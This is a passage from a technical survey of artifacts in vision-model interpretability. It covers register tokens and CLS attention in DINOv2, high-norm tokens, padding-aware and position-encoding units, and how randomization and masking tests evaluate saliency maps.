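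In a model with registers, the attention output o for the CLS token has two parts (leaving out the CLS token's attention to itself):

o = Σ aᵢvᵢ (over patches) + Σ aⱼvⱼ (over registers)

An attention head's output is a sum of value vectors from both patches and registers, weighted by attention. The attention map shows only the patch weights. Suppose the patches receive 90% of the attention in one model and 10% in another, distributed over the photograph in the same way. If each map is scaled to its own maximum, the two maps look identical, although the second model took most of its output from the registers.

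Attention maps normally leave out the registers. *AGNFormer I* (2026), which describes a transformer for the spectra of active galaxies, explains that attention plots disregard these tokens and that the maps then concentrate on more relevant regions. *ViT-5* (2026), a recent update of the vision transformer, says that registers help the CLS token attend to meaningful parts of the image. The patch weights alone don't support either conclusion if the registers supply most of the output.

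### How much of the output comes from the patches

Lappe and Giese studied the four sizes of DINOv2 with registers. They summed the last-layer attention from the CLS token to each type of token. Then they set the attention to one type to zero and computed the output from the other type alone.

| DINOv2 with registers | Parameters | Attention of the CLS token | Match with the full output |
|---|---|---|---|
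| Small | 21 million | Mostly to patches | Patch-only output matches almost perfectly |
| Base | 86 million | Mostly to patches | Patch-only output matches almost perfectly |
| Large | 300 million | Much more to registers | Patch-only output matches less well |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | Much more to registers, but varies widely | Register-only output matches better than patch-only |

In the giant model, the CLS token attended mainly to patches in some images and barely attended to them in others. A researcher therefore could not tell from the model's average across images whether a particular map is informative.

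The last column uses a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let each row of X be the full output for one image and each row of Y the partial output for the same image, after subtracting the average over all images. Then

CKA(X, Y) = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) / √(tr(XXᵀXXᵀ) · tr(YYᵀYYᵀ))

The matrix XXᵀ measures how similar the images are to one another in the full output, and YYᵀ does the same for the partial output. CKA is 1 when the two patterns of similarity match and near 0 when they are unrelated. Photographs from COCO and ImageNet gave the same result.

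A classification test supported the same conclusion. Lappe and Giese took one training image and one test image from each of 1,000 ImageNet classes, trained a classifier on the full outputs, and tested it on the partial ones. The classifier did poorly on patch-only outputs from the large and giant models. They conclude that these models do not extract class information from the patches in the last layer.

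That conclusion goes somewhat further than the test supports. A classifier trained on full outputs can fail on patch-only outputs even if they contain the class information, because they lie in a different part of the feature space. Training a second classifier on the patch-only outputs would show whether they contain that information. Either way, the patch sum is a poor substitute for the output that the map is supposed to explain.

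In Lappe and Giese's most striking example, the giant model produced a clean attention map for a photograph, but the cosine similarity between the patch-only output and the full output was −0.0092, meaning the two vectors were almost at right angles. They note that not every image shows such a large mismatch.

When the similarity is near zero, the patch sum is nearly at right angles to the output, but the patches can still contribute to it. For example, if the patch sum is (1, 0) and the register sum is (−1, 3), the output is (0, 3), which is at right angles to the patch sum. Removing the patches would change the output to (−1, 3).

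Registers start from the same learned values for every image, so any information they hold about a particular photograph must have come from other tokens in earlier layers. The photograph still determines the output, but an attention map of the last layer can't show which parts of the photograph that information came from.

### The CLS token's own memory

Removing the registers would not solve the problem, because the CLS token can play the same role. Each attention step adds its result to the token's previous value through a *residual connection*:

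new CLS = Σ aᵢvᵢ (over patches) + a_CLS v_CLS + previous CLS

If the CLS token already contains a nearly finished summary of the image before the last layer, that layer needs only small corrections from the patches. Its attention map then shows which patches those corrections came from.

Lappe and Giese examined the original DINOv2 models, which have no registers. In the small, base and large models, the CLS token changed sharply in the last layer, and both the patches and the token's previous value contributed substantially to the result. In the giant model, the token's previous value was a much longer vector than the patch contribution, and the token was already very similar to its final form one layer earlier.

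Vector length is a rough guide, since a few huge coordinates can dominate it. The CKA comparison is more convincing because it subtracts the average first, which cancels any coordinate that is the same in every image. The comparison also showed that patch-only outputs represented the full output poorly in the larger models.

Lappe and Giese recommend building future models without registers or a CLS token in the hidden layers. They did not train such a model, so the effect on accuracy is unknown.

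### Do high-norm tokens depend on the image?

If registers and high-norm patches can dominate the output, it matters whether they contain information about the image. Darcet and colleagues found that probes could predict an image's class well from high-norm tokens, which suggests that these tokens do. Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024) reached the opposite conclusion for the giant DINOv2 model in *SINDER*.

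Wang and colleagues compared the directions of high-norm tokens in 500 ImageNet photographs. Within an image, these tokens differed by an average of 3.1 degrees, compared with 72.8 degrees for patch tokens in general. When the high-norm tokens in each image were averaged, the averages differed between images by 5.5 degrees. They concluded that the tokens contain almost no local or global information about the input.

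The direction of the high-norm tokens could also be predicted from the model's weights, without any image. The method approximated each layer by a matrix, treating the image as a single token so that attention played no part, and multiplied the matrices together. Repeated multiplication pushes almost any vector towards the direction that the matrices stretch most. From about layer 20 onward, this predicted direction was very close to the tokens' actual direction.

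Lappe and Giese found the same pattern in registers. In the giant model's second-to-last layer, the longest register had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images. But a few enormous coordinates accounted for nearly all of it, and the normalisation step before attention shrinks them. This simplified example has one large coordinate that never changes and two smaller ones that depend on the image:

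| | Image A | Image B | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before normalisation | (400, 10, 0) | (400, 0, 10) | 0.999 |
| After shrinking the first coordinate | (4, 10, 0) | (4, 0, 10) | 0.14 |

The second row is closer to what the attention step receives. A linear probe can also ignore the first coordinate and use the other two, which explains how Darcet and colleagues could recover the class from tokens that Wang and colleagues found nearly identical.

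Wang and colleagues' figures are consistent with this explanation. Their high-norm tokens had an average length of 434, compared with 57.6 for ordinary tokens. Two vectors of length 434 that are 5.5 degrees apart differ by a vector about 42 long, almost three quarters of the average length of an ordinary token.

Later work supports the view that register tokens depend on the image. Jiang and colleagues found that a probe on a trained register in the large DINOv2 model identified an image's ImageNet class 83.1% of the time. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) found features that were active only on registers and responded to lighting, motion blur and artistic style.

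Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, trained networks to reconstruct photographs from DINOv2 tokens. The networks recovered some of the colour and texture from four registers alone, but missed most of the object detail. When the team kept an image's patches and inserted registers from a recoloured copy, the average colour of the reconstruction moved towards the copy, so the registers' content must vary between images.

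Registers seem to hold little reliable information about location. *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) searched for images that would produce a given set of register tokens, and the images it found had objects in the wrong places. An output that depends mainly on registers is therefore hard to trace to particular image regions.

A model may not use the image-specific part. In the large model, Jiang and colleagues replaced four trained registers with one artificial token made from their largest coordinates. The token's contribution to the other tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.834 with that of the original registers, so holding a few large values may be much of what registers do in that model.

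The CKA result is evidence that the giant model uses more than fixed register values. A register sum that was the same for every image would vanish when CKA subtracts the average, so it could not match the full output. This argument has a gap, because a register with a fixed value vector could still add a varying amount as the attention to it changes. Swapping registers between images just before the last layer would close this gap.

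### Registers do not bring the CLS token closer to the object

In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) gave each patch a *patch score*, the cosine similarity between its final token and the final CLS token. On ImageNet photographs with a single marked object, they then calculated a point-in-box score, the percentage of images in which the highest-scoring patch lies inside a box around the object.

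| Training | ResNet | Vision transformer | Transformer with registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 68.4% | 42.7% | 41.5% |
| Captions (OpenCLIP) | 53.9% | 39.8% | 37.6% |
| DINO | 71.1% | 45.3% | Not tested |

Registers removed the high-norm tokens but did not raise the score. The small drops mean little, since another table in the same paper gives a different score for DINO, 44.5%. The original DINO model has no high-norm tokens, yet its score is also far below that of the matching ResNet, so high norms can't be the main cause of the low scores.

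The gap between the two architectures is harder to interpret. A ResNet has no CLS token, so Shi and colleagues used a different calculation for it, comparing each position with the average of all positions. The score also needs a baseline, because if the boxes covered 40% of the average photograph, a patch chosen at random would score 40%. However, Shi and colleagues found that background patches made up most of the highest scores in a label-trained transformer, which chance would not explain.

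Attention compares a query with a key inside a layer, whereas the patch score compares the finished CLS token with a finished patch token. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, found that the normalisation step before attention reduces the similarity between the CLS token and the patches to about zero or below, and the attention step then raises it again. A high patch score therefore shows that a patch has come to resemble the CLS token, but not that the CLS token drew information from that patch.

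DINO's attention masks overlap objects well, but its highest-scoring patch is outside the object's bounding box more than half the time. When Shi and colleagues turned the patch scores into a mask instead of using only the top patch, DINO's overlap with the object was 47.7%, compared with 29.5% for a label-trained transformer of the same size.

### Masking, larger patches and windows

Shi and colleagues next covered parts of the input images. In a label-trained transformer, covering the highest-scoring half of the patches did not reduce accuracy, and in some cases raised it by 1.2%. Covering the lowest-scoring 70% reduced accuracy by up to 60%. Masked images are unfamiliar to the model, which complicates any such test (see "What randomization and masking tests can detect"), but unfamiliarity alone can't explain such a large difference.

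This is good evidence that a high patch score doesn't mark content the model needs. It fits less well with Shi and colleagues' description of the background as a "shortcut", because a model that relied on what the background shows should do worse when the background is covered. The result makes more sense if background positions merely carry information about the object, since those positions stay in the grid when their pixels are covered and could still carry that information.

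Shi and colleagues suspected two causes. Labels describe the whole image without saying where the object is, and attention lets every patch draw on every other. They tested these ideas by training transformers with larger patches, which reduced the share of background tokens by about 10%, or with attention restricted to small windows:

| Change | Point-in-box score | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
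| Patches of 28 pixels instead of 16 | 44% → 52% | 62% → 55% |
| Windows in four layers | 50.1% → 52.1% | 72.3% → 71.7% |
| Windows in all layers | 50.1% → 59.8% | 72.3% → 63.9% |

The window results support the idea that object information spreads through attention, because stronger restrictions raised the score further. The patch-size result is weaker evidence. A 28-pixel patch covers about three times the area of a 16-pixel one, so changing the patch size alters much more than the share of background.

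### Storage or absorption?

Darcet and colleagues proposed that large models reuse redundant patches as storage. If so, the problem should appear late in training and registers should fix it. Shi and colleagues instead propose that background patches absorb object information from the start, and that high norms are a late symptom of this.

The point-in-box scores fit the absorption account better than the storage account. The score of a label-trained transformer stayed between about 42% and 44% throughout training, while high-norm tokens in DINOv2 appeared only later in training. But the two accounts partly explain different things. A patch can resemble the CLS token without having a high norm, so the storage account could be right about high-norm tokens and still not explain the low scores.

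Shi and colleagues' remedy, LazyStrike, builds the CLS token from patch features that change little when smoothed across channels. It removed the high norms and raised DINO's point-in-box score to 69.7%. Some of that gain follows from the design, because a CLS token built from selected patches will resemble them.

*Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (Ma, Garg and Lucey, 2026) gives more direct evidence of how the information spreads. The study tracked background patches in the large DINOv2 model that ended up receiving more attention from the CLS token than any patch on the object. Around layers 13 to 15, these patches began to attend strongly to the CLS token, which received up to 40% of their attention. Their norms rose sharply around layer 17, and the CLS token began to concentrate its attention on them around layers 18 to 20.

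The order alone doesn't prove a cause, so the team limited how much attention any patch could give to the CLS token. Lower limits produced lower norms. Completely blocking this attention cut the average norm of the unusual patches from 523 to 124 and their share of CLS attention from 29% to 12%, while the object's share rose from 42% to 45%.

This supports part of the absorption account and suggests that the CLS token is one route by which information about the whole image reaches the background. That route isn't the only cause of high norms, because a norm of 124 is still more than twice that of ordinary background patches. The timing is also compatible with the neurons that Jiang and colleagues found in layer 17, which could amplify patches that have already absorbed global information.

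### Do cleaner maps outline objects better?

Registers often improve results on tasks that need detailed features. They greatly improved object discovery with DINOv2 (see "High-norm tokens and bright spots in attention maps"). Jiang and colleagues also report small gains for the large model in labelling every pixel of a scene (48.2% to 49.1%) and in estimating depth. The model with registers came from a separate training run, which may account for some of these small differences.

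Registers do not always improve results. In Wang and colleagues' tests on aerial photographs, registers lowered the giant model's score from 67.0% to 61.0% when it divided images into regions without labels, but raised its score from 76.5% to 80.0% when a linear classifier learned the regions from labels.

These tasks use the patch tokens directly, so they show that registers can improve the patch tokens. They don't test whether the CLS token's attention explains its output. Two studies came closer by turning last-layer attention maps into masks and measuring their overlap with objects in 4,276 ImageNet photographs:

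| Model and study | Without registers | With trained registers |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 Large, Jiang and colleagues | 38.3% | 33.9% |
| DINOv2 Large, Ma and colleagues | 55.2% | 52.0% |
| DINOv2 Giant, Ma and colleagues | 47.4% | 61.4% |

Both studies found slightly worse outlines in the large model with registers, though their absolute figures differ. The result also depends on the measure used. In the same comparison, Jiang and colleagues found that the share of correctly classified pixels rose from 87.6% to 91.4%.

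Registers made the giant model's attention map much better at outlining objects, yet Lappe and Giese found that this is the model whose output the patch sum represents worst. An attention map can therefore match an object closely and still explain the model's output poorly, so overlap with a hand-drawn outline does not test faithfulness.

### Which versions of the claim hold

The statement that "attention shows the object" combines several claims, and the evidence for them differs:

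| Claim | Models for which it holds | Models for which it fails or is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Some last-layer heads overlap the main object well | Original DINO, MoCo, MAE, BEiT | Much weaker in CLIP and ordinary label-trained transformers |
| Registers make the averaged map a better outline | DINOv2 Giant | DINOv2 Large, where overlap fell slightly |
| The patch sum represents the last layer's output | DINOv2 Small and Base with registers | Fails in DINOv2 Giant and is unreliable in Large, with or without registers |
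| The map shows which parts of the photograph the model used | Not established for any of these models | All of them |

Caron and colleagues mainly made the first claim, and it has held up. Lappe and Giese did not test the original DINO. Its published models are small or base-sized, so the third claim may well hold for them, but this is a guess because they were trained differently from the models Lappe and Giese tested.

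The last claim remains unsettled even for small models. By the last layer, patch tokens contain information from other parts of the image, so even an accurate account of which tokens the CLS token combined does not by itself show which pixels mattered. DINOv3 also uses registers, and no published study appears to have compared its patch-only and full outputs.

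## Neurons and learned features that respond to artifacts

Some researchers study what a single unit inside a network responds to and give the unit a name, such as "sky" or "dog's ear". The unit may be a neuron (in a convolutional network, usually one filter and its feature map) or a feature from a sparse autoencoder. Some units respond mainly to location or to a type of token, and the usual way of naming them can hide this.

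### How a unit gets its name

Researchers usually name a unit after whatever a person or a vision-language model finds in common among the patches that activate it most. For example, suppose a unit's activation is 10 for any patch in the top row of the image, plus up to 1 depending on how blue the patch is:

| Patch | Activation |
|---|---|
| Blue sky in the top row | 11 |
| Dark ceiling in the top row | 10 |
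| Blue sky in the middle of the image | 1 |
| Green grass in the bottom row | 0 |

Moving a patch of blue sky out of the top row lowers the unit's activation by 10, while removing the patch's colour lowers it by only 1. But in a large collection of photographs, the unit's nine highest activations would probably all come from blue sky, so a researcher would name it "blue sky".

Top-activating images can also mislead when a unit responds to something outside the region where it activates. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) points out that interpreting features from these images works only when the features are spatially localised. *Into the Rabbit Hull* describes "Elsewhere" features in the base-sized DINOv2, which were among the three most important features for classes such as rabbit, fox and cat. They were active almost everywhere except on the animal,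 so a heatmap would suggest that the model relied on the background. But they stopped activating when the animal was removed from the picture, which shows that they depended on it.

A good statistical match between a feature and a label doesn't prove that the feature detects what the label names. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, note that a feature can match a label through background cues or through things that often appear together. They built pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain or a striped belly. A feature named "striped belly" should switch on when the stripes appear, whereas one driven by location should not change. Of the measures they evaluated, only this test and their own matching score reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained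 ones.

### Filters that detect padding

Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023), in *Padding Aware Neurons*, searched three ImageNet classifiers for filters that detect the zeros around a feature map. Their method has three steps:

1. Run a batch of photographs through the network. Record each filter's activations separately for the top row, bottom row, left column, right column and centre of its feature map.
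2. Compare each border with the centre using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Keep the filters that score high on at least one border.
3. Rule out ordinary edge detectors. These respond to padding because the zeros form a sharp edge, while most of the centre contains no edges. Keep only the highest or lowest centre values, as many as there are border values, and compare again. A filter counts as padding-aware if both scores exceed 0.5.

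One ResNet-50 filter scored 0.53 on the top border in the second step but 0.0 in the third, so it was an ordinary edge detector. The table shows how many filters passed both steps, among those at least 3 × 3 in size:

| Network | Padding-aware filters | Share of filters tested |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81 | 2.0% |
| MobileNetV3 | 138 | 2.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 58 | 1.7% |

These counts are rough. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 more than doubles the count for ResNet-50, and the paper's breakdown of the MobileNetV3 filters by border adds up to 193 instead of 138. The third step is also less strict in deep layers. It compares the border with the most extreme 2% of the centre values on a 56 × 56 map, but with the most extreme 28% on a 7 × 7 map. About half of ResNet-50's padding-aware filters are in its last three tested layers, where the maps are 7 × 7 at the usual input size.

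The method also misses filters that get border information from earlier layers. One 3 × 3 filter in ResNet-50 responded most distinctively in the second row from the top, where it can't reach the padding. Its response disappeared when Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues replaced zero padding with reflect padding throughout the network. The padding-aware filters they illustrate also stopped distinguishing the border from the centre, which confirms that these filters had been responding to the zeros.

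Filters that detect only the bottom border were the most common type in all three networks. If such a filter is most active at the bottom of an image, a researcher could easily name it after grass, floors or feet.

To test whether padding-aware filters affect the output, the team switched only the 81 such filters in ResNet-50 to reflection padding. The average probability changed by more than 5% for about 210 of the 1,000 classes, falling by 9% for "drum" and rising by 10% for "cheetah". Switching the same number of other filters, spread over the layers in the same way, affected only a few classes. But even among the 5,000 validation images whose outputs changed most, only 67 got a different predicted label.

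The control is weaker than it looks because the other filters were chosen for not responding distinctively to padding, so changing the padding would affect them less anyway. The experiment shows that border activations affect the output, but not that the network uses them to determine an object's position.

### A group of neurons at the edge of the map

Padding can also make units look like a distinct type of neuron. In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) studied a network that predicts neural activity in a mouse's visual system from video. They showed the network moving gratings, lines and dots, recorded 2,000 units in each layer they examined, and arranged the units so that those with similar responses were close together.

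In the eighth layer of the network's convolutional encoder, some units formed a separate group that responded strongly to every stimulus, whatever its pattern or direction. The mouse retina has no such group, and in the visual cortex, unselective neurons are mixed in with the others.

The arm came from the padded edges of the feature maps. When the team sampled units only from the center of the maps, the arm disappeared, along with a rise in activity that all stimuli had seemed to cause at the start of a trial. Bertram and colleagues found similar edge units in a second model of the visual system.

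They still kept the units in their main analysis, arguing that the artifacts are "part of the network's normal operation" and that leaving them out would misrepresent its internal dynamics. This is a good reason if the aim is to describe the network, because the activations are real and later layers receive them.

That reason is weaker when the aim is to compare the network with a brain. The main text treats the unselective units as a significant departure from biology, but a retina has no zero padding, so this difference reveals little about how the network processes motion. The sampling also favoured highly active units, which probably made the arm look larger than it was. The paper illustrates its random-sampling checks with a later layer, which takes its input only from central positions.

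The team argues more broadly that the encoder lacks the stimulus-dependent changes over time seen in the retina and cortex. This conclusion doesn't depend on the arm, because without the edge units, the encoder's activity was almost constant after the first time step.

### Features for rows and columns

Transformers can have location-driven units too. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders with 3,840 features on an early layer of each of four vision transformers with learned position embeddings. They found 18 to 24 position features in each model, about 0.5% of the total. In one model, nine features each covered a band of one or two rows, and nine others did the same for columns. Together, the bands covered the grid in order.

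To separate position from content, the team shuffled the patches' contents but left the position embeddings in place. The bands stayed where they were. They also appeared in the same places on photographs of cockatoos, a golf cart and a volcano, so no semantic label would explain them.

These few features were active on 14–31% of tokens, while more than half of all features were active on less than 0.5%. The models also relied on them. When the team swapped the features' values between the same patch positions in different images, accuracy fell by at most 0.7 percentage points. Swapping them between different patches of the same image lowered accuracy by another 24 to 31 points in the three models that had a classifier. One such swap changed a model's label for an unaltered photograph from "coffee pot" to "water jug".

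Removing the features doesn't remove all position information. When the team set them to zero but kept the part of the activations that the autoencoder could not reconstruct, a probe still identified a patch's exact position 57–93% of the time.

Mannes and colleagues found no comparable features in transformers with rotary embeddings. They measured how strongly a feature favours one row by dividing its average activation in its most active row by its average over the whole grid. The ratio is 1 for an even response and 14 for a feature active in only one of 14 rows. The position features in the four models averaged between 5.2 and 9.8 for rows and columns, while no feature in the rotary models they screened exceeded 3.4.

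Rotary models can still contain position information. Pawlowsky and colleagues showed that a linear probe can predict a patch's coordinates almost perfectly from DINOv3's features. The autoencoders were also less reliable on rotary models. In one model, replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction noticeably changed the amount of spatial structure, even with no features removed.

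### Features that occur only on registers

*Into the Rabbit Hull* used a much larger autoencoder, with 32,000 features, on the base-sized DINOv2 with registers. It used entropy to measure how each feature's activation was spread over the model's 261 tokens (256 patches, four registers and the CLS token) in 1.4 million images. The entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token i. It ranges from 0 for a feature that occurs on a single token to about 8 for one spread evenly over all tokens.

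Most features had high entropy, meaning they could occur almost anywhere. Hundreds, at most about 3% of the total, occurred only on registers, and one occurred in every image but only on the CLS token. Others were limited to part of the grid, such as the left side or the bottom. The paper suggests these may reflect position embeddings or regularities in the training photographs. A shuffling test like that of Mannes and colleagues could distinguish between the two explanations.

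Entropy can miss broad position features. A feature that is equally active on every patch in the left half of the grid, and nowhere else, has an entropy of 7, close to the maximum. Three broad features, which encoded whether a token was on the left, on the right or at the bottom, stood out instead because they were active across the whole dataset. The paper also describes "border concepts", but these respond to the outlines of objects, not the edge of the image.

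### Do registers carry meaning and high-norm tokens texture?

*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* compared the two kinds of token by training a separate autoencoder on each, using layer 8 of the small DINOv2. The register tokens came from the version with registers, and the high-norm tokens were the 2.37% of patch tokens with the highest norms in the version without them. A vision-language model then described the nine patches that activated each feature most. According to the descriptions, register features responded mainly to high-level concepts, and high-norm features mainly to background and texture.

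The team next set five features to zero and measured how much the cosine similarity between the model's original and altered representations fell:

| Tokens used to train the autoencoder | Five most active features removed | Five least active features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Registers | 48.17% | 47.05% |
| High-norm patches | 0.31% | 0.28% |
| All tokens, model without registers | 0.65% | 0.30% |
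| All tokens, model with registers | 7.86% | 7.39% |

The study concludes that register features are about 150 times more important for stable representations than high-norm features. But removing the least active register features did almost as much damage as removing the most active ones, so the damage probably doesn't reflect what particular features represent.

The procedure may explain the similar results. The autoencoders allow only six active features per token. If the team chose the least active features from those six, the two sets of five shared at least four features. If they chose from all the features, the least active ones were already zero, and removing them changed nothing. The 47% drop would then have come from replacing the registers with an imperfect reconstruction. A run with the reconstruction alone would settle the question, but the published results don't include one.

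The team instead suggests that the model breaks down once too many registers are disturbed. Replacing one register with its average value lowered the similarity by only about 0.01, but replacing a second brought the drop to about 0.50. This explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the 48% figure measures a general breakdown, not the importance of high-level concepts.

The two main figures also come from different models. When the autoencoders covered all tokens, the drop was 12 times larger in the model with registers (7.86% against 0.65%), so some of the 150-fold difference probably comes from the models or their autoencoders rather than the type of token.

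A more basic problem with the high-norm half of the comparison is that the small DINOv2 has no separate high-norm group (see "High-norm tokens and bright spots in attention maps"). The 2.37% of patches that the study selected are probably just the upper end of an ordinary range, so the 0.31% drop may show only that changing a few ordinary patches has little effect. Repeating the test on randomly chosen patches would show whether the selected ones behave differently.

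The names of the register features are also uncertain, because registers don't correspond to image patches and the paper doesn't explain how it matched their features to patches. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, the register-only features, such as those for lighting and blur, did not correspond to object categories. The two studies used different model sizes and autoencoders, so both could be right, but it is not yet established that registers carry high-level concepts.

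The study notes that its results cover only one layer of the small model. The researchers have also trained autoencoders on the large DINOv2, which does have a distinct high-norm group, so they could repeat the comparison there.

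## What randomization and masking tests can detect

Researchers found most of the artifacts described so far through experiments designed for the purpose, such as using a blank input or shifting the patch grid. They also use general tests that work with almost any heatmap method. Randomization tests randomize the network's weights and check whether the heatmap changes. Masking tests cover the pixels that the heatmap marks as important and check whether the network's output changes. The two kinds of test detect different artifacts, and both can create new ones.

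### Random weights and random labels

A heatmap of a trained network should differ from a heatmap of a network that has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues turned this idea into two tests. In the random-weights test, they randomized a trained network's weights layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the map at each step. In the random-labels test, they trained one network on correct labels and another on shuffled labels, which it had to memorise. If a method gives both networks the same map, the map can't explain how the first one links images to their correct labels.

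Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which works like gradient saliency but also discards negative gradients at every ReLU, failed. Its maps are sharper and look more convincing than plain gradient maps, but they hardly changed when all the weights were randomized. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies these maps by Grad-CAM's, failed too.

The team also ran an edge detector, a fixed filter that uses no model or training, on the same photographs. Its output looked very similar to some of the saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird in such a map may believe that the network recognised the bird by its shape, when the map shows only where the photograph has edges.

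Convolution can produce these edges without any training. In the smallest network that Adebayo and colleagues analysed, one random filter slides over the image, a ReLU removes negative outputs, and the network adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby filter positions have a positive output. Here is a version with one row of pixels and the filter weights −2, 1 and 0.5 (the row continues unchanged on both sides):

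| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Filter output before ReLU | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Gradient of the sum | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient is zero except around the step in brightness, so the map shows an edge although the filter has learned nothing.

### Does a failure always count against the method?

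Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the results of randomization tests depend on the task. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a correct map of a trained network should highlight the digit, and a map of a random network may well do the same. Similar maps therefore don't prove that the saliency method ignores the network.

They therefore designed tasks that required the trained network to use specific information. In one task, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs when the network was untrained, but only the espresso after training.

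This shows that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. The original result still holds for ordinary photographs of single objects, where the maps look the same with and without training. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that the modified test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones, since both methods they tried passed.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. Researchers often compare the maps before and after randomization with the structural similarity index (SSIM), where a lower score means a bigger change. For matching patches of two maps A and B, it is

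SSIM = (2μ_Aμ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Here μ is a patch's mean, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance between the patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If both maps are unrelated noise, σ_AB is about zero and so is the score. A method that outputs random dots would therefore get an almost perfect result. Gradient maps are often noisy, which gives them an advantage over smoother maps.

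Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation did worse than gradient saliency on the weight-randomisation test but much better on a masking test. More recent results also suggest that how much a map changes after randomisation is a poor guide to its quality. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, randomised ten layers of a pretrained ResNet-50 and scored the change as one minus the absolute correlation between the old and new maps. Gradient saliency scored 0.998 and Grad-CAM 0.904. Yet on the same dataset of pet photographs, Grad-CAM's highest values fell on the animal more often than gradient saliency's did.

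Randomising only the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour unchanged. The lower layers still respond strongly to some parts of the image and weakly to others, and random weights above them tend to preserve that difference. If one group of activations is at least ten times as large as another group of the same size, Binder and colleagues' formula gives at most about a 3% chance that both groups raise a unit's output and the weaker group raises it more. In networks like ResNet, signals can also bypass a randomised layer through skip connections. When the team randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, the class scores remained clearly correlated with the original scores, so a faithful map should also stay partly the same.

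Binder and colleagues recommend treating the weight randomization test as pass or fail. A method fails if its maps hardly change even when all the weights are random, and failing is still a good reason to reject it.

### Which artifacts the weight test catches

The weight randomization test can detect a pattern that also appears in an untrained network. It misses patterns that arise during training, because randomizing the weights removes them, so the map changes and passes the test.

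| Pattern in the map | Present without training? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Object edges from convolution | Yes | Caught if the edges dominate the map |
| Checkerboard from strided layers | Yes | Caught if the grid dominates the map |
| Dark margin from padding | Yes, on average | Caught only by looking at the margin separately |
| Smooth blobs from enlargement | Yes, but in different places | Missed |
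| Bright spots from high-norm tokens | No | Missed |
| Border bars that the model uses as a shortcut | No | Missed |

Experiments support the first two rows, while the others follow from how each pattern arises. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) give the clearest example of the checkerboard in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*. They randomised the object detector Faster R-CNN and found a grid in its guided backpropagation maps. The grid kept SSIM with the original maps high, even though the grid had shifted across the image.

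The maps for a different detector, EfficientDet-D0, changed as expected with all four methods tested. This detector has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation gives the same result as the plain gradient. The comparison used only 15 images and relied partly on visual scoring, but it shows that a failure can depend on the network's architecture as well as the explanation method.

High-norm tokens are the most important artifact that the randomization test can miss. They form only during training, so a randomized DINOv2 should have none. The bright spots they cause in the attention map would disappear, and the map would easily pass the test. Passing would show that the spots depend on training, but not that the model used the image content of those patches.

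The random-labels test might work better for a transformer trained on labels, such as DeiT-III. If high-norm tokens formed in the same plain patches regardless of the labels, the spots would appear in the maps from both the original model and one trained on shuffled labels, showing that they don't depend on the labels. The test would require training that second large model.

### Deletion and insertion

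Masking tests change the image but not the network. The most common are the deletion and insertion tests, which Muzellec and colleagues used to tune their gradient filter. Deletion removes pixels from the image, starting with those ranked most important, and insertion adds them in the same order to a blank or blurred image. Both tests record the class score after each step and summarize the scores as the area under the curve, (1/d) Σ c(i), where d is the number of pixels in the image and c(i) is the class score after i pixels have been removed or added.

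Masking tests can catch some errors that the weight randomization test misses, because covering a patch that the map wrongly highlights doesn't change the class score. They can't distinguish an idle pattern, such as a spot created by interpolation, from a misread one, such as a high-norm token. Covering the patch with grey may not remove the high-norm token, since these tokens often form in plain patches. This may be one reason Shi and colleagues could cover half of a transformer's patches without lowering its accuracy.

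If a classifier relies on a shortcut introduced by processing, such as border bars, covering the bars lowers its score, so a saliency map that highlights them does well on a masking test. The map is faithful to the classifier, but a researcher still has to notice that the bars have nothing to do with the object.

### How the fill colour can reverse a ranking

Every masking test must replace the covered pixels with something. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) follows the usual practice of using zeros for deletion and a blurred copy of the image for insertion. Zero means black if the program covers the pixels before normalisation, but the average colour of the training images if it covers them afterwards.

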